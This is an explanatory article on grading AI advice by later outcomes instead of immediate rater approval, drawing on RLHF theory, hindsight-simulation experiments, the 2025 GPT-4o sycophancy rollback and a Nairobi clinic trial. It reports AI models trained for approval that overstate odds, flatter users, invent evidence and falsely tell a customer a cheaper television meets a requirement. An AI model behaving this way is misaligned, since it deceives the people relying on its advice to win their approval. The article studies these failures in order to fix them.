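# Scoring AI Recommendations Against Later Outcomes Instead of Rater Approval

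## What can be graded when an AI gives advice?

An AI system gives advice when it recommends one course of action over another, such as appealing a decision, turning down a job or seeing a doctor this week. Developers score this advice to compare systems and to train better ones. They usually rely on rater approval, in which a person or another AI model judges straight away whether the advice is good. The alternative is outcome-graded evaluation, in which developers wait for the consequences and score the advice against what happened, under a rule they fixed in advance. Weather forecasters have long checked their predictions against the weather.

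*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, in which people wanted to know what they should do. About three-quarters of these requests concerned health, work, relationships or money. An automatic classifier then checked the conversations for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, and flagged 9% of them. These grades were assigned without any data on outcomes. The researchers could not tell from the transcripts how people had acted on the guidance, and they proposed follow-up interviews to find out.

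### The forecast, the recommendation and the result

To score advice by outcomes, we have to specify what they are outcomes of. Suppose an insurer has refused to pay someone's claim, and the person asks an AI whether to appeal. The AI replies that an appeal has a 90% chance of success and that the person should file one. The later calculations also use this example.

Part of that reply is a forecast, a statement about what will happen, given here with a probability. Anyone can check it once the appeal has been decided. Another part is a recommendation to file the appeal. A recommendation is advice to take one course of action rather than another, and it doesn't need a probability. A third thing to grade is how the person fared after receiving the advice, including the money, the hours of paperwork and the months of worry.

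An AI's forecast, its recommendation and the person's outcome can differ in quality. The AI may be right that an appeal has a 90% chance of success, yet its recommendation to appeal may be poor if the claim is worth $40 and the appeal takes two working days. The recommendation may be right and the person may still lose, since one in ten such appeals fails even when the forecast is exactly right. Or the person may do well because of an appeal they already planned to make before consulting the AI. How someone fared is therefore weak evidence about the advice without some idea of how they would have fared without it.

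Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build that comparison into their definition of a good adviser. They consider settings such as radiology, where an expert makes a first judgement, an AI advises, and the expert makes the final decision. The value of the advice is the improvement over what the expert would have decided alone, minus a penalty for the effort of dealing with the advice. Only advice that contradicts the expert can improve the decision, but the expert has to spend time sorting out the disagreement and may end up siding with the wrong answer. A less accurate model can therefore be the better adviser if it is right in the cases where this particular expert tends to go wrong.

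To measure how people fare, researchers need a comparison group. In a British trial with 2,302 participants, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that about three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with an AI later reported following its advice. Yet the group as a whole had no lasting gain in well-being over people who had chatted with an AI about their hobbies. A trial like that takes weeks and many participants. The forecast is much easier to score, but hardly anyone asks for advice just to get an accurate forecast.

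### How raters grade advice now

The most familiar way to grade an AI's reply is with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it, which take almost no effort to use. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily picked the thumbs when a reply was unhelpful or irrelevant, while one said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Even so, most people don't use the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examines a chat tool for software developers in which users rated about 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. Someone who asks about an insurance appeal and rates the reply will probably do so while it is still on the screen, months before the insurer decides.

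In paired comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Arena, a public website, runs such contests between AI models and hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess, to the votes. Developers also pay people to compare answers, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the rater will still prefer one of them. If one answer puts the chance of a successful appeal at 90% and the other at 60%, the rater's vote doesn't show which estimate was closer.

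For professional advice, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public example in law and finance, contains 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, with a weight between −10 and +10. An answer can lose points for discussing a section of the American tax code that has no bearing on the question. A rubric for the insurance adviser might give points for naming the filing deadline and deduct points for inventing a clause in the policy. Both matter, and an expert can check them when grading the answer. The rubric cannot include whether the appeal would succeed, because nobody knows that at the time of grading.

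Some researchers ask raters to consider what would happen after someone follows the advice. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged everyday advice on points such as clarity, effectiveness and tone, and ranked the answers against one another. The researchers also asked them to imagine the person following the advice consistently over the next few months. This is probably as close to an outcome as a rater can get without waiting for one, but the rater is still imagining what happens.

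The rater is increasingly a language model. Developers give it some criteria and another model's answer, and it returns a grade, a method usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. In an early test that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites, strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, though later work found that judges favour text they wrote themselves. Akyürek and colleagues compared their own judges with experts on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The best judge's agreement with the experts was 0.605, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.589.

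A model can stand in for an expert rater fairly well on this kind of task. But these comparisons measure the model against the opinions of people who had not seen an outcome either. A model could agree with them perfectly and still repeat every mistake they make about what will happen.

### How ratings become training

Ratings also shape the models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

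The reward model learns its numbers from the paired choices, by way of the same Bradley–Terry formula. If it gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either one. If A's score is two points higher, a rater should pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. The scores therefore predict raters' choices. In the insurance case, they would estimate how much people like being told to appeal, without using the result of the appeal.

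Companies now combine this signal with others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers when it sets rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, then withdrew it within days. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback nonetheless remains central to this stage of training, and that most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term.

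### What a later grade needs

Suppose the AI had told the policyholder only that "an appeal may be worthwhile". No outcome could count against that. If the appeal succeeds, the adviser was right, and if it fails, well, the adviser did say "may". To make the advice scorable, somebody has to pin it down before the result comes in:

"File the appeal. There is a 50% chance that the insurer will agree to pay the refused claim in full, in a written decision dated by 30 June."

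The 50% replaces "may", and "worthwhile" is now split into an event that either happens or doesn't and a recommendation to file. That recommendation rests on a judgement that the likely gain is worth the trouble. The 50% doesn't cover this judgement, so the recommendation needs its own score.

The rewritten version also has a resolution rule. Resolution is when the outcome of a forecast or recommendation becomes known, and the rule states in advance what will count as each outcome. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasters, every question specifies the exact event, measurement source and date that settle it. In the rewritten version, the source is the insurer's letter. The rule must also cover less clear cases, such as a partial payment, a withdrawn appeal or an insurer that has still not answered on 30 June. If these are left until afterwards, it is tempting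 to settle them for or against the adviser. *CruxBench* (2026), another forecasting test, counts only events between a start date and an end date, and drops a question as unresolvable if the evidence is indirect or conflicting.

Such rules are hard to write. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of AI agents to write them in bulk. The agents first drafted "proto-questions", which conveyed the general idea but were too loose to settle objectively, and then added precise criteria. Other agents checked each refined question for ambiguity and whether its answer could be looked up. Of 14,073 refined questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. A human expert carefully reviewed 100 of those and rejected three. A government shutdown had stopped the data collection for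 one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figure needed for the other two. From this sample, the team estimates that about 4% of its questions are void, compared with roughly 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

Someone also has to record the advice verbatim, with its date, because people tend to remember a forecast as better than it was once they know the answer. The score also needs a baseline. Of the 1,499 questions, about 29% resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who answered "no" every time, without reading the questions, would have been right about seven times in ten. That accuracy only reflects the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all comparable cases. An adviser deserves credit for how much it improves on that baseline.

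One outcome reveals little about the quality of a forecast. If the AI gives an appeal a 70% chance of success and the appeal fails, the forecast may still have been excellent, because appeals with a 70% chance fail three times in ten. Bosse and colleagues explain that a probability describes a range of possible results, but we observe only one draw from it. It therefore takes many questions to distinguish an accurate forecast of 70% from an inaccurate one of 60%.

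### Two hundred appeals

Suppose the invented adviser has 200 clients. It tells each one the chance of winning an appeal against a refused insurance claim, using only three different percentages. For simplicity, all 200 appeal regardless of what they are told, and every appeal is decided.

| Chance the AI gave | People | Won | Lost | Share who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
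| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 68 | 132 | 34% |

The base rate is 34%, or 68 wins in 200 appeals. An adviser who knew that figure and nothing about the individual claims would have told everyone 34%, and this is the obvious rival for the AI to beat. (Strictly, nobody has the 34% until the last decision arrives. An evaluator who wanted to name the rival beforehand would use the win rate from earlier years.)

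Some of the AI's accuracy can be read from the table without a scoring formula. The AI ranked the groups correctly, since people who were given a higher number won more often. Its 50% forecast was exactly right, but its 20% and 90% forecasts were too high. The 90% forecast was the one most likely to please clients, yet 12 of the 40 people who heard it lost. A thumbs-up from any of those 12 on the day they got the advice would have looked the same as one from the 28 who won.

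## Why can advice that pleases its raters turn out badly?

Suppose the invented adviser had told one of its 40 most hopeful clients that her appeal had a 70% chance of success, which was the true figure, instead of 90%, and that appeals are slow. She would probably have liked that reply less. She rates the advice before hearing from the insurer, so she has to predict how the appeal will go, and nearly everything she knows about that comes from the adviser. If the adviser promises more, she expects more and rates the reply higher.

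When developers train a model on clients' ratings of its advice, overly optimistic replies become more common, even if nobody tells the model to exaggerate. A client may rate the advice carefully and honestly, but she is reporting how good it looks to her, and the advice itself has influenced that judgment. The harm comes later, when she has put weeks into an appeal she might have skipped, or has turned down a settlement because she expected to win.

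### How training enlarges a mild preference

A slight liking for good news sounds harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn it into a strong habit. They were studying agreement with users' mistakes, but their result covers any trait that an answer may have, such as an overstated chance of success. In an idealised version of RLHF, training reweights every answer the model might give:

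probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × reward)

Training weights each answer by the factor e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. A trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to get larger weights, that is, if the trait and the weight have a positive covariance across the original model's answers.

Suppose the insurance adviser overstates the odds in 20% of its answers before training, and raters prefer an overstated answer to a sober one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. With this same mild preference, training raises the share of overstated answers to 27% when β is 1, 65% when β is 5, and 94% when β is 10.

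Real ratings don't always favour pleasing answers over correct ones. Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. The researchers then imitated stronger training by drawing increasing numbers of replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. Agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Selecting for reward therefore favoured the correct answer on most of these prompts, though a rater could look up the answers to these questions.

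Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt. If they are right, this matters a good deal for advice, because the person who presses the thumbs-up button is usually the one who asked.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of the rater's prediction problem. They start with utility, which measures how well things go for the person after the conversation. It adds up the rewards r at each later step t, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less:

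U = Σ γ^t × r(state of the world at t, person's action at t)

The expected utility depends on two things. One is the actual state of the world, s, such as whether the policy covers the claim. The other is the person's state of mind after the conversation, z, because it determines what they do next. Writing the expected utility as EU(s, z), we can define two values:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states that the person believes in

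hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states that a separate world model predicts

A world model here is any system that predicts what will happen. The advice affects z in both definitions, as it should, because advice works by changing what people do. In the foresight value, the advice also affects the beliefs used to take the average. An adviser can therefore raise the foresight value just by making someone too optimistic about what will happen.

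A client has a claim worth $1,000 and a true 10% chance of winning. Filing the appeal would cost her $200 in fees and lost time. If the AI tells her the true figure, she works out that filing would lose her $100 on average, so she doesn't file and expects to gain nothing. If the AI tells her 90%, she files and expects to gain $700. The false figure therefore has the higher foresight value, $700 compared with $0. But filing still loses her $100 on average, so the true figure has the higher hindsight value, $0 compared with −$100.

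The adviser no longer has an incentive to exaggerate, because exaggeration doesn't change the outcome that the rater sees. It can score better only by steering people towards actions that turn out well. Liang and his co-authors point out that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes, so long as the mistakes don't depend on what the adviser told the client. They prevent that dependence by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A bad world model could still lead the adviser to give bad advice, suited to a world that doesn't exist, but it would not reward the adviser for deceiving people.

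The rater also has to see far enough ahead. If the rater sees only the first N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two advisers can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 at N = 0 and about 0.13 at N = 40.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

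Liang and colleagues then trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation covers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the details, but the customer has to ask for them. The customer also has one absolute requirement, such as a television with an 8K screen. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to chatbots from two competing businesses and chose the one with the better service. The researchers collected 10,000 such choices per setting for training.

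In the RLHF version, the simulated customer gave its preference right after the conversations. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it decided what to buy and learned how the purchase turned out before giving its preference. The researchers simulated these outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. In the variant called partial hindsight, the customer learned only whether the item it bought met the requirement.

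The researchers scored utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television and wanted the cheapest. Set A ($1,860) and set C ($1,438) had 8K screens, so buying A would score 0.77 and buying C would score 1. Set B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't state the screen type. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B was the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

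As RLHF training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B finished with an average rating of about 4.9 out of 5 and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing. When trained with partial hindsight, the same model finished with a lower rating, about 3.8, but a utility of +0.18. The team also found that satisfaction and utility diverged in the restaurant and course settings.

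In another run, the researchers had the small Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes too. It was less accurate than the 70B model, but utility was still positive, at 0.12. This fits the argument that the world model's independence matters more than its accuracy, at least in a task this simple.

They also ran a study in which 200 people each went through one shopping scenario with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

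| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots look about equal if you read only the first column. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how well those people did. The ratings did correlate for the chatbot trained with hindsight, probably because its answers were more often true and people had reason to be pleased with them.

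These experiments show that the mechanism can operate, but they provide little evidence of how large its effect is in the products people use. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are small models from 2023 and 2024, and simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. When the team compared the simulated customers' choices with those of 30 real people, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer in every case, but there were only ten cases. In the human study, people spent about five minutes on an assigned task and read replies that the chatbot had generated beforehand. The set-up also makes deception unusually easy, since the customer can't look up the television anywhere else. Field trials are needed to measure how far ratings and results diverge under ordinary conditions.

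Partial hindsight can also miss a better option that the customer never learned about. In one failure that the team reports, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher had the right racks, so even in hindsight the customer would have had no reason to mark the chatbot down without knowing that another qualifying model cost $180 less.

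A false claim about a television is easy to catch afterwards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines subtler ways of disregarding the truth, including weasel words and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In its tests, some of which used marketplace conversations, RLHF made models markedly more indifferent to the truth. Checking each sentence for errors would miss paltering because the statements are all true.

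### A disputed experiment

The best-known earlier evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. The right answers in these tasks already exist, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness directly.

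Wen and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, two with stories and one with programs. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness. The judges also accepted more of the wrong outputs, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one story version and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained story model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong choice. When they trained on true correctness instead of imitated human judgement, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

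For a time this was a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In some 86–88% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the main thing left to learn was persuasion.

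The critics reran one of the two story versions with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The original model had ended near 50%, which is chance with two options. The critics did not rerun the other versions or repeat the study with human judges.

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that withholding the story was realistic, because a human rater in a hurry can't check a long article either. They also note that training software commonly cuts off long texts.

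The critics have the stronger argument about the original numbers. A team that trains a model to answer questions about a story should let the model read it, and the 2024 results are a poor guide to what RLHF does when no information is missing. But some information is always missing when raters judge advice. Even if developers give them everything available at the time, they can't know later events such as the insurer's decision.

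When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back into their improved set-up, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. In that run, the missing information kept the model from improving but did not make it worse, which suggests caution about how much harm to attribute to the missing information alone.

### The GPT-4o update

The critics accept that training for approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. Their doubts are about paid annotators, who have no stake in the answer. The best-documented case with users is the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

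OpenAI says it finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

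The tests before the release had mostly looked good. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The company had trained the model partly on user approval and then relied on user approval to check the result, so the check was unlikely to catch sycophancy.

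OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT remembers past conversations, and the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data probably added to the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and its account includes no data on what happened to people who took the model's advice.

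The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, whose unease had been the only useful warning. The testers had not seen any outcomes either, but they knew what the model was supposed to do and weren't asking it for help with their own lives.

Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt included someone's claim that it was right. They shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable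 source.

The tendency to back down in conversation had a different origin. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept it, but every version with further training abandoned it more often than its base model did. This included versions trained only on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training therefore can't be the whole cause, and a developer who stopped using ratings would probably still see some sycophancy.

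### When the rater knows what happened

Even when a rater has seen the outcome and judges honestly, comparisons can teach a model the wrong probabilities. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for models that predict the consequences of an action.

Of the 60 clients to whom the insurance adviser gave a 50% chance, 30 received full payment, 30 received nothing and none received half. Suppose developers want a model to learn the probabilities of "full", "half" and "nothing" from comparisons. For each client, a judge who knows the result sees two of these options and picks the one closer to what happened.

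| Comparison | 30 clients paid in full | 30 clients paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full or nothing | Full wins | Nothing wins |
| Half or nothing | Half wins | Nothing wins |
| Half or full | Full wins | Half wins |

Every comparison comes out 30–30. Bradley–Terry training adjusts the model's probabilities so that, for each pair,

share of comparisons that A wins ≈ p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The model can fit three even contests only by giving each candidate a probability of one third. It therefore predicts half payment a third of the time, although half payment never occurs. Half payment wins comparisons because, though wrong, it is close to the actual outcome whichever way the appeal goes. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since the judge's answers are already correct and the formula fits them perfectly.

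Developers can recover the right answer from the same comparisons if they take the judge's rule into account. "Half" beats "nothing" whenever the real result is full or half, so p(full) + p(half) = 1/2. "Half" beats "full" whenever the real result is nothing or half, so p(nothing) + p(half) = 1/2. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so p(half) = 0 and the other two are 1/2 each.

Shi and colleagues ran the experiment with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it mustn't touch. They simulated 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction and delay, so they knew exactly how often each of the 12 possible results occurs. They started with a small language model that already predicted the risk of an accident to within 2.4 percentage points on average, and trained it further on comparisons by a truthful judge. After Bradley–Terry training, the model assigned between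 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability to results that never occur under the given conditions. In one case, it predicted a 36.7% chance of an accident when the true chance was 20.0%.

The harm depended on which results the model gave too much probability. Many were accidents, so the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Changing the risk threshold corrected those decisions, but choosing the new threshold required the true frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers removed the physically impossible results from the list, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average loss from bad decisions was small.

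The robot experiment tested one small model on one simulated task with one kind of judge. A chatbot's reward model also differs, since it scores whole answers and doesn't estimate how often events occur. The result matters for an adviser that gives people percentages it learned from comparisons. The researchers also trained a copy of the model directly on the result of each push, and it assigned only 0.4 percentage points of probability to results that never occur.

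## What did trials find when they measured both ratings and outcomes?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated shoppers, reading tests, and a simulated robot arm. Four studies followed real people for longer. Their subjects were clinic patients in Nairobi, British adults with personal problems, Kenyan business owners, and computer scientists. In each study, researchers collected opinions of the advice or ideas and checked what happened when people acted on them.

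### Better notes, similar recoveries

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called AI Consult in these clinics. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reads the entries and comments on them, with a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can follow the advice or ignore it.

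The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient would likely apply it to the next. They gave the assistant to 52 officers and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and could analyse 9,347. The patients didn't know which group their officer was in.

Six Kenyan family physicians, each with at least ten years of experience, read the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. The AI group did better on all three. The odds of a better rating (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.74 times as high with the AI for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. Differences of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

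The physicians also read 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. They judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Among the 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey on the day of their visit, the median score was 4 in both groups. These scores are weak evidence about the AI's advice, since patients never saw the AI's screen and were rating the whole visit.

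Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days later to find out how they had fared. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Two of the physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the AI. The outcome therefore also depended partly on judgement, but these reviewers, unlike the earlier raters, knew what had happened to the patient afterwards.

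Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). So the best estimate is that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

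The raw percentages make the AI look slightly harmful, and the adjusted ratio makes it look helpful. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

The adjusted ratio comes from a model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. It therefore relies largely on comparisons within the same clinic, and that can reverse the result. Suppose there are only two clinics, and one of them treats sicker people:

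| Invented clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

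Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their data, but something similar may have happened, judging by their patient numbers. Each clinic had only about six officers, so randomisation left many clinics unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals would make the AI look worse because of where its users worked.

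The adjusted figure is the better guide and came from the planned analysis. When the researchers also adjusted for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the ratio moved slightly further in the AI's favour, to 0.72. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The result still calls for caution because its direction depends on the adjustment.

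### Why a modest benefit remains possible

Only 196 patients in the whole analysis had a treatment failure. If the AI prevented a quarter of failures, we would expect about 70 in its group and 94 in the other. But chance commonly moves counts of that size by eight or ten in either direction, and by more when patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so it could easily hide a real difference of 24.

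The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Under the same statistical assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take well over 30,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events, and the team decided not to extend the study.

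The physicians needed only 2,000 sets of notes to find a clear difference because every set gets a grade, whereas only about one patient in fifty has a treatment failure. Expert ratings are attractive for this reason and for their speed, and a developer with a few hundred cases may have no other measurement precise enough to use.

So the trial doesn't show that the experts were wrong to prefer the AI group's notes. The AI probably doesn't halve treatment failures, but a reduction of a fifth or a quarter is still quite possible. The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

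### From the notes to the patient

Better notes might also do patients little good, however large the trial, partly because the AI may have written some of what the physicians graded. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so a fuller note might reflect a better consultation or just pasted text. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they checked. Among patients with a fever, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it, though the groups were small and the difference could be chance.

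Another reason is that officers often didn't fully follow the advice. They followed the red alerts fully in about 20% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the ratings of the alerts, the failure rate depended on how busy clinicians used the advice as well as on the advice itself.

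An earlier study at the same clinics shows how much depends on who does the grading. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, and others at Penda. Here are the main results, arranged by who was judging:

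| Who judged | What they found |
|---|---|
| Clinicians using the AI | All survey respondents said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect "substantial" |
| GPT-4.1, reading the notes | 19% fewer diagnostic errors, 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Independent physicians, reading the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Patients, by telephone | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without; not statistically significant |

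The AI judge rated the tool more favorably than the physicians did, and the people using it were the most enthusiastic. In the patients' answers, the fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a reduction of about 12%, close to the 13% fall in treatment errors that the physicians found. The patients' answers are consistent with the physicians' estimate, but also with no benefit at all.

The physicians' figures also show that treatment errors and treatment failures are only loosely connected. Korom and colleagues calculated that the AI prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits, or in roughly 7% of visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the AI. Yet in the later trial, at the same chain of clinics, only 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Most of the errors physicians identify evidently cause no harm that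 a phone call on day 14 would detect. Many patients recover from a cough or a fever whatever the officer prescribes. Other errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or untreated high blood pressure, may cause harm much later or to someone else.

Expert ratings could thus be a poor surrogate for recovery within two weeks and still measure something valuable. The randomised trial found one immediate saving. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run.

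The results come from a single private chain that already audits its clinicians closely, so there may be less room for improvement than elsewhere. The model is also much less capable than current ones. A stronger model might give better advice, but this would improve outcomes only if officers followed it.

### Personal advice and well-being

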